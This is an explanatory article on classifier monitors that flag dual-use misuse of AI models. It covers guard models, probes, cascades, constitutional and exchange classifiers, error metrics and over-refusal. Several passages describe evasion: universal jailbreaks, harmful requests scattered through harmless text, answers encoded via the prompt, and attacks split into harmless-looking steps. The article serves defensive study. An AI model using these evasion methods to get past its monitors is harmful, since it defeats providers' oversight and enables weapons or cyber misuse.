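# Classifier monitoring of dual-use requests to AI models: conversational context and boundary errors

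## What is a dual-use request, and how does a monitor judge one?

A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get such requests especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, where researchers and attackers often need the same help. Each company has a written policy on what users may get help with. To enforce it, the leading companies run a monitor alongside the model, a classifier that reads the interaction and flags suspected misuse. The monitor can mistakenly stop people whose work the policy allows or miss people whose work it forbids.

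A user might type "Scan this network and list the open ports." A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections for a service, such as web pages or remote login, and a port scan tries ports in turn to find out which services answer. Administrators do this to learn what their own network exposes. According to its official guide, the free scanning program Nmap has millions of users, who use it for network discovery, administration and security auditing.

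Intruders run the same scan. Its results can help an attacker choose where to move next and which weaknesses to exploit, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Remote System Discovery* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A related entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Network Service Discovery* (2017), records in a later update that the attackers who used wipers (malware that destroys data) in Poland in 2025 listed the devices on a network with off-the-shelf scanners. The legal risk also depends on how the tool is used. According to Nmap's *Legal Issues*, proper use helps protect a network, but improper use can in rare cases get somebody sued, fired or jailed.

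Providers' policies put the scan between benign and prohibited use. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests for its model Claude Fable 5 into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Scanning publicly accessible systems counts as low-risk dual use, but breaking into a system found by the scan would be high-risk dual use, even for a professional tester with a contract. A boundary case is a request so close to the policy's line that informed people may disagree about it, or that the same classifier may judge differently after a rewording.

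### The monitor and the model's own refusals

Two mechanisms can stop the scan. The model may decline because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests, and this refusal comes out as ordinary text. The monitor may also flag the request, and the provider's software may then withhold the answer. The monitor is a separate system that usually outputs a score or a label, and the provider can make it stricter or looser without retraining the model.

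In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study from Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason for using classifiers as well as refusal training, which is that current training techniques do not hold up well enough against people who set out to defeat them. OpenAI gives a further, design-based reason in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its strongest models. It trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

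The model and its monitor can also set different limits. OpenAI uses its monitors to restrict some riskier dual-use help that the model's own training would allow. A monitor's error rate is therefore not the error rate a user experiences. Over-refusal means that the system as a whole denies help that the policy allows, and under-refusal means that it gives help that the policy forbids. A system could over-refuse even if its monitor never raised a false alarm, because the model itself might decline too readily.

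A monitor can work before, during or after the model's answer. Before the answer, it has only the user's side of the conversation, and Kramár and colleagues studied monitors of this type. During the answer, it can also react to what the model is producing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity while the answer streams to the user. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the stream pauses while a separate check examines the content, and the system then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. After the session, there is time to review the account more slowly. OpenAI may escalate accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. For its earlier GPT-5.6 models, it described automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations.

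Waiting gives a monitor more evidence but less chance to prevent harm. A review at the end of the week might show that one account has scanned forty unrelated companies, which no single request would have revealed, but by then the scans are over. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes the same point about data theft, which cannot be undone once the data has left the victim's systems.

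### Four kinds of monitor

**Keyword rules** are the simplest method. The provider lists words or patterns, and the monitor flags any text that contains one. A rule on "open ports" would flag the scan request, but it would also flag a student's question about what an open port is and miss a request to "see which services answer on these machines".

**Guard models**, such as Meta's well-known Llama Guard family, are language models trained to label text safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories. They handle rewording far better than keyword lists do, but Pramod and colleagues note that guard models are often limited to their original categories. If the list omits a type of attack, the guard model has no proper label for it.

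**Language models prompted with a policy** get the rules at the time of use, in a prompt that also contains the text to be judged, and return a verdict. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), a paper on chemical misuse, tested both approaches. It ran Llama Guard 4 without a custom policy, then gave an exact chemistry policy to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built to apply whatever policy it receives, and looked for "allow" or "disallow" in the reply. However, Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable capability could double the cost of the service.

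**Activation probes** avoid most of that cost by reusing work the main model has already done. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. The simplest version multiplies the activations x of each token by a list of learned weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

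score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. Practical probes are more complex, but still tiny compared with the models they monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 adjustable parameters for a model with 501 billion.

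Providers also chain these monitors in a cascade, where a monitor that uses little compute settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a monitor that uses more. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two cut-offs on a probe's score. Requests below the lower cut-off pass, requests above the upper one are flagged, and a prompted language model decides the rest. The combination erred less than either part alone, though the error bars were wide, and it sent about 8% of prompts to the language model. OpenAI also uses two tiers. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then places the answer in a written taxonomy of threats.

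### What a monitor sees and how it decides

Whether a monitor takes the conversation into account and whether it applies a set of rules are separate design choices. People often treat them as alternatives, which causes most of the confusion in comparing monitors.

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. The view is the part of an interaction that the monitor receives, which may be one message, a prompt with its answer, or the whole conversation so far. The widest view is the full trace, the complete record of a session's messages, tool calls and tool results. The cadence is how often the monitor gives a score, for instance after every message or only after the model's own. The scoring function rates how suspicious the content in view is.

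Suppose a user asks an AI model to "Scan this network and list the open ports," ten messages after mentioning that they had guessed a neighbour's Wi-Fi password. A monitor that receives one message at a time gets only the scan request, while a monitor that receives the whole conversation also gets the message about the password. Whether the earlier message matters depends on the policy. If the policy permits port scans without conditions, a monitor that applies it faithfully will pass the request either way. If the policy forbids scans of networks that the user has no permission to touch, the earlier message decides the case, and a monitor without it lacks the information to decide. A user can also obtain a scanner without asking for one in any single message. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), an essay from a security company that tests AI models, observes that a port scanner is just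 a script that lists addresses plus some code that connects to a given port, and a user can ask for those on different days.

How much view a monitor needs therefore depends partly on the policy. For its high-risk category, Anthropic holds that the difference between legitimate and harmful work lies in who is doing it and under what authorization, and a single message rarely settles that. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, go the other way. They would have policies set aside the user's stated purpose, since an attacker can simply lie about it, and grade the technical substance of the request: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage that attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how far the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.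 A monitor could apply most of that to one message. (Linder and colleagues do not think this sufficient by itself, because small requests can add up to a large attack.)

Then there is the decision rule. A monitor can apply fixed written rules, or it can follow a boundary that it has learned from labelled examples. Either goes with either view:

- A keyword filter on single messages has a narrow view and fixed rules.
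- The language-model classifiers that Alfano and colleagues used as a comparison have a wide view and fixed rules. They read the conversation up to a marked passage, work from a prompt with 42 detailed policy questions, and return a number from 0 to 100 for that passage.
- A probe that scores one prompt at a time has a narrow view and a learned boundary.
- The probe that Alfano and colleagues built has a wide view and a learned boundary, since it carries a running memory from token to token through the session.

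Whether monitors that read the conversation beat fixed rules is therefore two questions, which need separate experiments. One experiment keeps the decision rule and shows the monitor more of the conversation. The other keeps the input the same and replaces written rules with a learned boundary. A test that compares a keyword filter on single messages with a probe on whole sessions changes both, so its result can't show which change made the difference. The comparison by Alfano and colleagues comes closer to isolating the decision rule, because the probe and the language-model classifiers could both draw on the earlier conversation. It still doesn't isolate the rule fully, because the probe read activations while the classifiers read text, and the probe had learned from about a million labelled passages of the same type.

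Written and learned boundaries overlap in practice. Alfano and colleagues got their labels from a language model that worked through a fixed chart of policy questions, so their probe indirectly learned a boundary that somebody had written down. A language model that applies a written rule about "unauthorized" scans also relies on its learned sense of what the word covers. The two approaches differ in how the provider changes the boundary, since it can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, whereas a probe needs new labels and new training. In future work, Alfano and colleagues aim to develop a probe that takes its policy as a prompt.

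### Counting right and wrong flags

Most monitors give a score, and the provider picks a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags. Suppose a provider tests a monitor on 1,000 requests that experts have already sorted into 100 harmful and 900 harmless ones, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |
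| All requests | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and flags 80 of the harmful requests and 45 of the harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all requests that it flags, 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. So a monitor with a false-positive rate of 5% can be wrong in more than a third of its flags, and this share is higher in real traffic, where misuse is much rarer than one request in ten.

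Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more requests, both harmful and harmless. It might now catch 90 of the 100 harmful requests and stop 135 of the 900 harmless ones, which raises recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 15% but cuts precision to 40%. The monitor's ability to tell the two kinds apart stays the same. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Port scans of public systems belong to a category that overlaps heavily with this margin, so the monitor may block an administrator's request for a scan even if no one at Anthropic thinks it dangerous.

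Because recall and the false-positive rate move together, either figure means little without the other. Researchers often fix one and report the other. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, and Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds so that the monitor flags at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration sample. Another common measure, AUC (the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate), covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some papers report a partial AUC, which counts only the thresholds with few false positives, because providers would not run a monitor that stopped a large share of their customers.

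Two monitors with the same false-positive rate may still flag the administrator's harmless requests at very different rates, because the overall figure depends on which harmless requests were in the test. A monitor that flags every harmless port scan could still have a low false-positive rate if most of the test consists of recipes and essays. Kramár and colleagues keep separate counts for harmless traffic unrelated to cybersecurity and for "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The rate also depends on what is counted. Alfano and colleagues count a session as flagged if any one passage in it crosses the threshold, so a long session of legitimate network maintenance gives the monitor many more chances to make an error than a single question does.

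## How well do fixed written rules work when each message is judged alone?

The simplest monitor checks each message on its own against rules that people wrote in advance. It costs little to run, and anyone can look up the rule behind a flag. It can make errors because it misapplies a rule or because the message lacks the facts the rule depends on. Published error rates seldom separate these two causes.

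### From a written policy to a verdict

A guard model such as Llama Guard learns most of its policy in training. People write a list of harm categories, label many example texts under it, and train the model on the labels. In use, software puts the user's message and the list into a template, and the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with a category if the message is unsafe. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe", so a provider can still adjust the threshold, but it can't easily change what a category means because that is stored in the trained weights. A general list of harms will not include, for example, a company's rule that port scans are allowed only on networks the user has permission to test.

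OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gets its policy at the time of use from the deployer (the company that runs the service) and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. DynaGuard, another guard model, also takes its rules from the user. Software then has to find the verdict in the model's reply. Some replies may contain no usable verdict, so the deployer has to decide whether to pass those messages, block them or send them to human review.

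When a policy allows port scans only with permission and the message doesn't mention permission, the verdict depends on a default. Allowing these requests by default lets intruders through, while blocking them stops administrators who have permission but didn't think to mention it. A deployer who leaves the default out of the policy leaves the decision to the model, whose verdicts may vary with the wording.

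### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's two-tier monitor runs a topic filter before the reasoning model that applies the policy. In the version that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes, the larger models have more than one topic classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the reasoning model. The system blocks any answer that the reasoning model, which is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, places in the high-risk parts of the threat taxonomy. A student's question about how viruses copy themselves would trigger the filter, but the reasoning model would label it harmless and the student would get an ordinary answer. A false alarm at the filter therefore uses computing time, but the student loses an answer only if the reasoning model also errs.

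OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It describes a system that scans messages in the conversation, but doesn't say how much of the earlier conversation the reasoning model receives. To catch cyber abuse, OpenAI has expanded the context its monitors use for accounts it considers high-risk, which suggests that they use less context for ordinary accounts.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured the recall of the whole two-stage system:

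| | Overall | Prompt | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

Presumably, the prompt column covers the user's message and the generation column covers the model's answer. If so, a monitor limited to the user's message would have missed about one in eight harmful items in biology and one in four in cybersecurity.

The overall figure also puts a limit on how bad each stage can be. The filter has to catch the harmful content and the reasoning model then has to label it high-risk, so

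overall recall = (filter's recall) × (reasoning model's recall on what the filter passes on)

Neither factor can exceed 1, so if their product is 94.8%, each factor is at least 94.8%. In cybersecurity the product is 80.6%, so we know only that each stage's rate is at least 80.6%. The published figures aren't enough to tell which stage causes the shortfall.

OpenAI gives neither precision nor a false-positive rate beside these numbers. That is a serious gap, because a monitor that blocked every biology question would have a recall of 100%. OpenAI built the test set from borderline conversations in real traffic, cases its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in traffic. Recall may well be higher on blatant requests than on this set, but the set contains only misuse that somebody at OpenAI had already noticed or imagined.

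OpenAI is less worried about a single miss in biology because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps. If an attacker needs three forbidden answers, and the monitor misses each one independently at the rate in the table, the chance of getting all three is about 1 in 7,000 in biology (0.052³) and about 1 in 140 in cybersecurity (0.194³).

The weakest part of that calculation is its assumption of independence, since someone who finds a wording that works will use it again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found such reusable wordings ("universal jailbreaks") for cybersecurity in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact text of the policy and live feedback on the classifier's labels. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported. By the release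 of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that earlier cyber jailbreaks no longer produced successful exploits on its benchmark, though its own searches had found new ones that needed fixing.

Some outside evidence suggests that the classifiers catch requests the model lets through. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions of the model with the biology classifiers on and off. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. Versions with the full production safeguards always refused them. After SecureBio reported its findings to OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request. The benchmark was a single task made up of requests the system should refuse, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the classifiers stop.

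SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and properly answered 99% of safe ones. These figures include refusals from any source, so they don't measure the monitor's recall or false-positive rate.

### A chemistry test with matched controls

*ChemGuard-MS* (November 2026) tested whether guard models respond to danger or just to chemistry and odd phrasing, which recall on harmful requests alone can't show. It used the same requests for 13 compounds that source records mark as risky and 13 matched harmless controls. Each request appeared in 16 forms that kept the compound and the chemical task unchanged, so each of the three guard models (Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety) judged 208 requests per group. A request counted as restricted if the guard model blocked it or held it for review.

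| Guard model | Restricted, risky compounds | Restricted, control compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 26.0% | 34.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Llama Guard restricted the harmless compounds more often than the risky ones. Its recall was 26% and its false-positive rate 34%, so a monitor that flagged requests at random would have done no worse. Without the control column, it would look like the most protective of the three. The 8-point gap may be chance, because with 13 compounds in a group, a single compound that the model always restricts moves the rate by 7.7 points. But there is no sign that Llama Guard restricts risky compounds more often than harmless ones.

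Llama Guard's verdicts depended on the wording instead. After one kind of rewriting it blocked every request in both groups, and after another it let through only one of the 13 controls. The comparison slightly favors gpt-oss-safeguard, which had a chemistry policy, while Llama Guard used its built-in categories. But the policy didn't help much, since gpt-oss-safeguard still passed nine in ten requests about risky compounds.

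In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-safeguard was far too strict. *ChemGuard-MS* gave it requests about 12 risky compounds and 6 near-controls, identifying each compound by name and by structure, in 90 conditions. In most families of prompts, it restricted both groups alike. When the requests had an academic framing, it restricted all 72 about risky compounds and all 36 about controls. The two experiments used different request forms and protocols, so their results can't be combined into one error rate. But they show that a model with a written policy in its prompt can be far too lax in one set-up and far too strict in another. In both, the model mostly failed to separate the compounds that the policy was meant to separate.

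*ChemGuard-MS* also tested language models on the narrower task of deciding whether a request asks to describe a compound, protect against it, make or alter it, or acquire it. Some prompts asked only for the category, while others imposed a formal structure on the analysis. The formal structures lowered macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. It fell from 0.781 to 0.636 with a structure called a typed graph and from 0.825 to 0.812 with one called an intent lattice. The lattice missed fewer requests to make or alter a compound, raising recall from 75% to 95%, but it cut recall on purely descriptive requests from 95% to 65%, which could mean more false alarms.

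Rewording can also cause trouble for classifiers that don't use written rules. One classifier, which compared requests by their learned numerical representations, caught 44 of 53 restricted requests in one test, with two false alarms. On unfamiliar phrasing, it caught 31 of 58 and wrongly stopped 22 of 197 harmless requests.

The system that *ChemGuard-MS* proposes gets much better results from a fixed rule, by splitting the question in two. A small trained classifier decides what the user wants to do. Registries of controlled substances and molecular comparisons supply the evidence about the compound. The rule then combines the answers:

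- Requests for description or protection pass, whatever the compound.
- Requests to make, alter or acquire a flagged compound get blocked.
- The same requests about an unflagged compound pass if the evidence is complete, and go to review if it isn't or if the classifier's answers conflict.

The test covered 82 compounds that US regulators began controlling after 2016 and 410 reference compounds. The system blocked 93.9% of requests to make, alter or acquire the 82 controlled compounds and held the rest for review. It let through 98.3% of descriptive and protective requests, and the few it stopped all came from two templates that contained operational vocabulary. It interfered more with ordinary chemistry work, blocking or holding 25.1% of requests to make, alter or acquire the reference compounds. The developers had examined the wording of all the request templates beforehand, so the system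 would probably make more errors with live users.

Much of that success comes from a rule whose terms software can look up. Registry matches helped flag 59 of the 77 compounds the system blocked. But a registry goes out of date. *ChemGuard-MS* revisited past scheduling decisions, screening each compound using only the regulatory records that existed before the decision. Screening by structural similarity and physical properties flagged 57 of 58 compounds whose core structure was already in those records, but only 33 of 49 whose core structure was new.

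### When the guard model and the policy disagree

An off-the-shelf guard model comes with someone else's definition of what is unsafe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) measures how far that definition departs from a written policy and builds a correction for it. To get reference judgments, the paper had a language model apply the policy to two public datasets of single prompt-and-answer exchanges. Adherence is the share of the guard model's verdicts that match the reference.

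The correction leaves the guard model alone and adds a step after it:

1. The guard model gives its verdict, safe or unsafe.
2. A probe reads the guard model's internal state and estimates the probability p that the verdict is right under the deployer's policy.
3. If p is below one half, the system reverses the verdict.

The method uses separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Using two probes raised adherence over a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons. The method can work because a guard model starts out as a general language model, and training it to label harm mostly changes its decisions. Features that matter to another policy may therefore remain in the model even if they don't affect its own verdict.

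| Guard model and dataset | Adherence, before → after | Missed unsafe items recovered | Safe items blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70.3% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38.3% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 80.6% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 34.6% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
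| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29.1% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 54.6% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the guard models erred in different directions. Beaver was too lenient for this policy, and the correction made it block more safe items as well as more violations. WildGuard blocked 12% of the safe items, and the correction nearly halved that while also catching some of the violations it had missed. In three of the six rows, the correction reduced both wrongly blocked safe items and missed violations, which moving a threshold can't normally do. This suggests that some of the error in off-the-shelf monitors comes from a mismatch between their policies and the deployer's, and that a deployer can remove part of it without showing the monitor more of the conversation.

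The gains measure agreement with one language model's reading of the policy. That model agreed with the human labels on about 92% and 93% of items in the two datasets, so the corrected guard models now disagree with it about as often as it disagrees with people. Adherence rose in four of the six cases when scored against the human labels. Both datasets deal with harm in general, and the results may not carry over to expert questions in biology or cybersecurity. The probes also need access to the guard model's internals, which a company that rents a classifier over the internet usually doesn't have.

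Sandoval and Topcu also tested a rule that two of the three guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, had not been trained on. The rule treats an assistant's promise to help with something harmful as a violation, even if the answer contains nothing harmful yet. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both models' recall was about twelve points lower on this rule than on the rules they were trained on. The correction brought each model's recall to within 1.8 points of its level on those rules.

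### The case for fixed rules

Written rules are still useful because a deployer can show them to a regulator, a customer or a new employee, and they can argue about them before anyone gets blocked. The framework for cybersecurity refusals by Linder, Segal and colleagues takes this approach furthest, and Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* explains the motive with a pair of prompts that differ only in their stated purpose. Both are requests to find and extract credentials in a cloud system, then delete the logs. Three leading language models refused one prompt and complied with the other.

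Under the framework, experts ignore the stated purpose and rate the request low, moderate or high on five parameters. For this pair, the experts found that full compliance would carry out core steps of the theft, and they rated the risk moderate and the required expertise low to moderate. They judged the benefit to defenders to be limited and thought legitimate users would seldom make such requests. A policy is a rule that uses these ratings to decide which requests to permit. One very restrictive example permits only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it permits neither prompt.

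Such a policy is easy to audit because it covers a finite number of profiles. Five parameters with three levels each allow 3⁵ = 243 profiles, and the restrictive policy permits 54 of them (one level of risk, two levels of benefit and any level of the other three). A reviewer could read the whole list in an hour and object to particular entries, but nobody can inspect the boundary inside a probe or a guard model this way. Irregular itself expects a policy this strict to block many useful defensive requests, and it offers a decision tree over all five parameters as an alternative.

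Consistency is harder to achieve. A written rule always gives the same verdict for the same profile of ratings, but someone still has to rate each request, and "moderate risk" is a judgment call. Experts currently do this by hand. Irregular notes that practical use would require automatic classifiers trained on the experts' labels, and those could be as sensitive to wording as the guard models in the chemistry test. Rewording a request could then change its ratings, and so its verdict, even though the rule stayed the same.

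The most solid advantage of written rules is that they are quick to revise. A deployer can change the restrictive policy by editing one line and immediately know the effect on all 243 profiles. Moving a learned boundary takes more work. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced new categories of harm into simulated traffic, their system needed a median of 600 freshly labelled items per episode. It repaired 79 of 100 episodes within its labelling budget and flagged the other 21 for retraining of the guard model. Editing a policy changes what the monitor should do, but with a prompted model like gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer still has to test whether the verdicts changed, preferably with harmless controls included.

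The framework also rates each prompt without regard to the rest of the conversation or the user's history. Irregular lists this as one of the framework's two main limitations, citing the GTG-1002 attack as an example of a job split into harmless-looking requests. It suggests extending the ratings to sequences of prompts.

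## Does judging the answer together with the prompt reduce errors?

An exchange classifier judges the prompt and the answer together, which is the smallest step beyond judging a single message. Anthropic adopted one after finding that its earlier design, which checked prompts and answers separately, missed content that looks harmless when only half the exchange is visible. Anthropic's own tests suggest that the change reduced misses without increasing refusals, but this result is based on only a handful of successful attacks. An independent experiment gives better evidence that access to the answer reduces both kinds of error, though it tests a slightly different change.

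### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

Anthropic's first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a constitution, which is a policy that people write in plain language. It lists restricted topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list is there mainly to limit over-refusal. A language model writes example prompts and answers for both lists, and software varies them by paraphrase, translation and known jailbreak techniques. The classifiers learn the boundary between restricted and permitted content from these examples.

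The system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the prompt before the model answered. The output classifier read only the answer and estimated, after every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer at that point.

About 183 active participants attacked the prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak that got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and trained new classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests, fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the new version, compared with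 86% against the model alone. The new version refused an additional 0.38% of conversations and required 23.7% more computation.

### Adding the prompt when judging the answer

Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that scatter a harmful request through harmless material, which the input classifier can miss, and answers that make sense only to someone who has the prompt, which the output classifier can miss.

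Such tricks also tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack of this kind and to 32% under another. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two, because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

Anthropic's exchange classifier first checks the prompt by itself. Then, as the model writes, it receives the answer in batches of tokens and judges them together with the prompt. In a sample of 1,000 from Claude.ai, prompts averaged about 19,000 tokens and answers 600, so the classifier stores its computations on the prompt instead of repeating them for each batch. Anthropic did no special training for this and let its input classifier continue into the answer.

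To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to attack both. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate per query.

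Two is a small number, though. Suppose the exchange classifier were no better than the older design. We would then expect 13 × 226/695 ≈ 4.2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, the chance of finding 2 or fewer is

e^(−4.23) × (1 + 4.23 + 4.23²/2) ≈ 0.21

A result this good would occur by chance about one time in five. That figure treats the older rate as exactly known, but the rate is based on only 13 events, and allowing for this uncertainty raises the probability to about one in four. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because one skilled attacker can find several vulnerabilities while a thousand unskilled ones may find none.

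The two designs also differed in ways unrelated to the prompt. The older one used a small internal model to check answers, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5, and the whole safeguard needed about 50% more computing power. A larger model might have caught more harmful answers even without the prompt. The exchange classifier also guarded Claude Opus 4, while the older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change in guarded model matters much, since earlier work found that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on its classifiers.

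There is still good reason to expect the prompt to help, because the meaning of an answer can depend on a code agreed in the prompt. A classifier that sees only the answer then lacks the information to recognise that meaning, however large the classifier is. But many disguised answers are recognisable without the prompt, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 13 vulnerabilities depended on the classifier not seeing it. Running Haiku 3.5 on the answers alone and then on the same answers with their prompts would show whether the prompt helps.

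### The same classifiers with and without the answer

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, ran a more controlled test of a related change. They put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available language models and had another language model label each answer by whether it complied with a malicious request. The labels matched those of two human annotators on 95% and 93% of a sample. They then trained five classifiers on prompts with answers and tested each one with and without the answer. The test set had 6,998 exchanges, about 249 of them harmful.

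| Classifier | Recall, prompt alone → with answer | Precision, prompt alone → with answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 61.0% → 75.5% | 46.5% → 64.4% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 66.7% → 75.1% | 45.9% → 61.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% → 87.6% | 7.1% → 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 59.0% → 75.9% | 49.0% → 57.6% |
| LAYA | 61.4% → 71.5% | 47.8% → 60.3% |

Both measures rose for all five models. For DeBERTa-v3, the figures imply that misses fell from about 97 to 61 and false alarms from about 175 to 104. Moving the threshold couldn't have reduced both kinds of error, so the answer must have supplied information that the prompt lacked.

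The very large gain for Llama Guard 3 is partly an artefact of how the classifiers were trained. Mishra and colleagues trained every classifier with answers, then removed the answers to get the prompt-only scores. Those scores may be worse than those of a classifier trained on prompts alone, which they didn't test.

I would put more weight on a different objection, which concerns what counts as an error.

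The labels here describe the answer, and at least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Blocking a malicious prompt with a safe answer counts as a false alarm, but the user loses nothing if the model was going to refuse anyway. Over-refusal by the whole system would therefore fall by less than the table suggests.

The experiment also adds the answer to the prompt, whereas Anthropic's older design already judged both, but separately. Mishra and colleagues didn't test classifiers on answers alone, so we can't tell from their results how much seeing the prompt helps a classifier that already sees the answer. Their prompts were single questions, mostly general or meant to hijack a model's instructions, and didn't focus on expert biology or cybersecurity.

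Judging the answer together with the prompt helps only if the classifier can use the added text. Before the extra training, WildGuard's precision rose from 6% to 50% when it received the answer, but three of the five classifiers gained little. After the training, the classifiers needed only the first 30% of the answer to reach roughly 85–95% of the score they got with the whole answer, on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds. That supports stopping answers midway, although the researchers didn't run a complete system that does so.

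For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) of Microsoft had people rate 1,250 prompts and their answers for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Forty answers were more harmful than their prompts, and 32 of those followed prompts rated safe. A monitor that checked answers only after a harmful prompt would have missed all 32. But none of the 32 reached the highest severity level, and 29 were at the lowest harmful level.

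Language models were much worse at grading the answers than the prompts. GPT-5 found 92% of the harm in prompts but only 48% in answers. Hu and colleagues examined 329 grading errors on answers and found that 233 were false alarms. Educational explanations and alarming vocabulary accounted for most of the errors overall. The study's categories are far from weapons research, but a chemistry tutor's answers also contain educational explanations and alarming vocabulary.

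### Two stages to cut the cost

The exchange classifier used a lot of compute, so Anthropic next split the work between two classifiers. A small model checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a model about three times its size, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. As in OpenAI's two-stage monitor, a flag from the first stage doesn't block anything by itself, so Anthropic could set that stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of recorded attacks.

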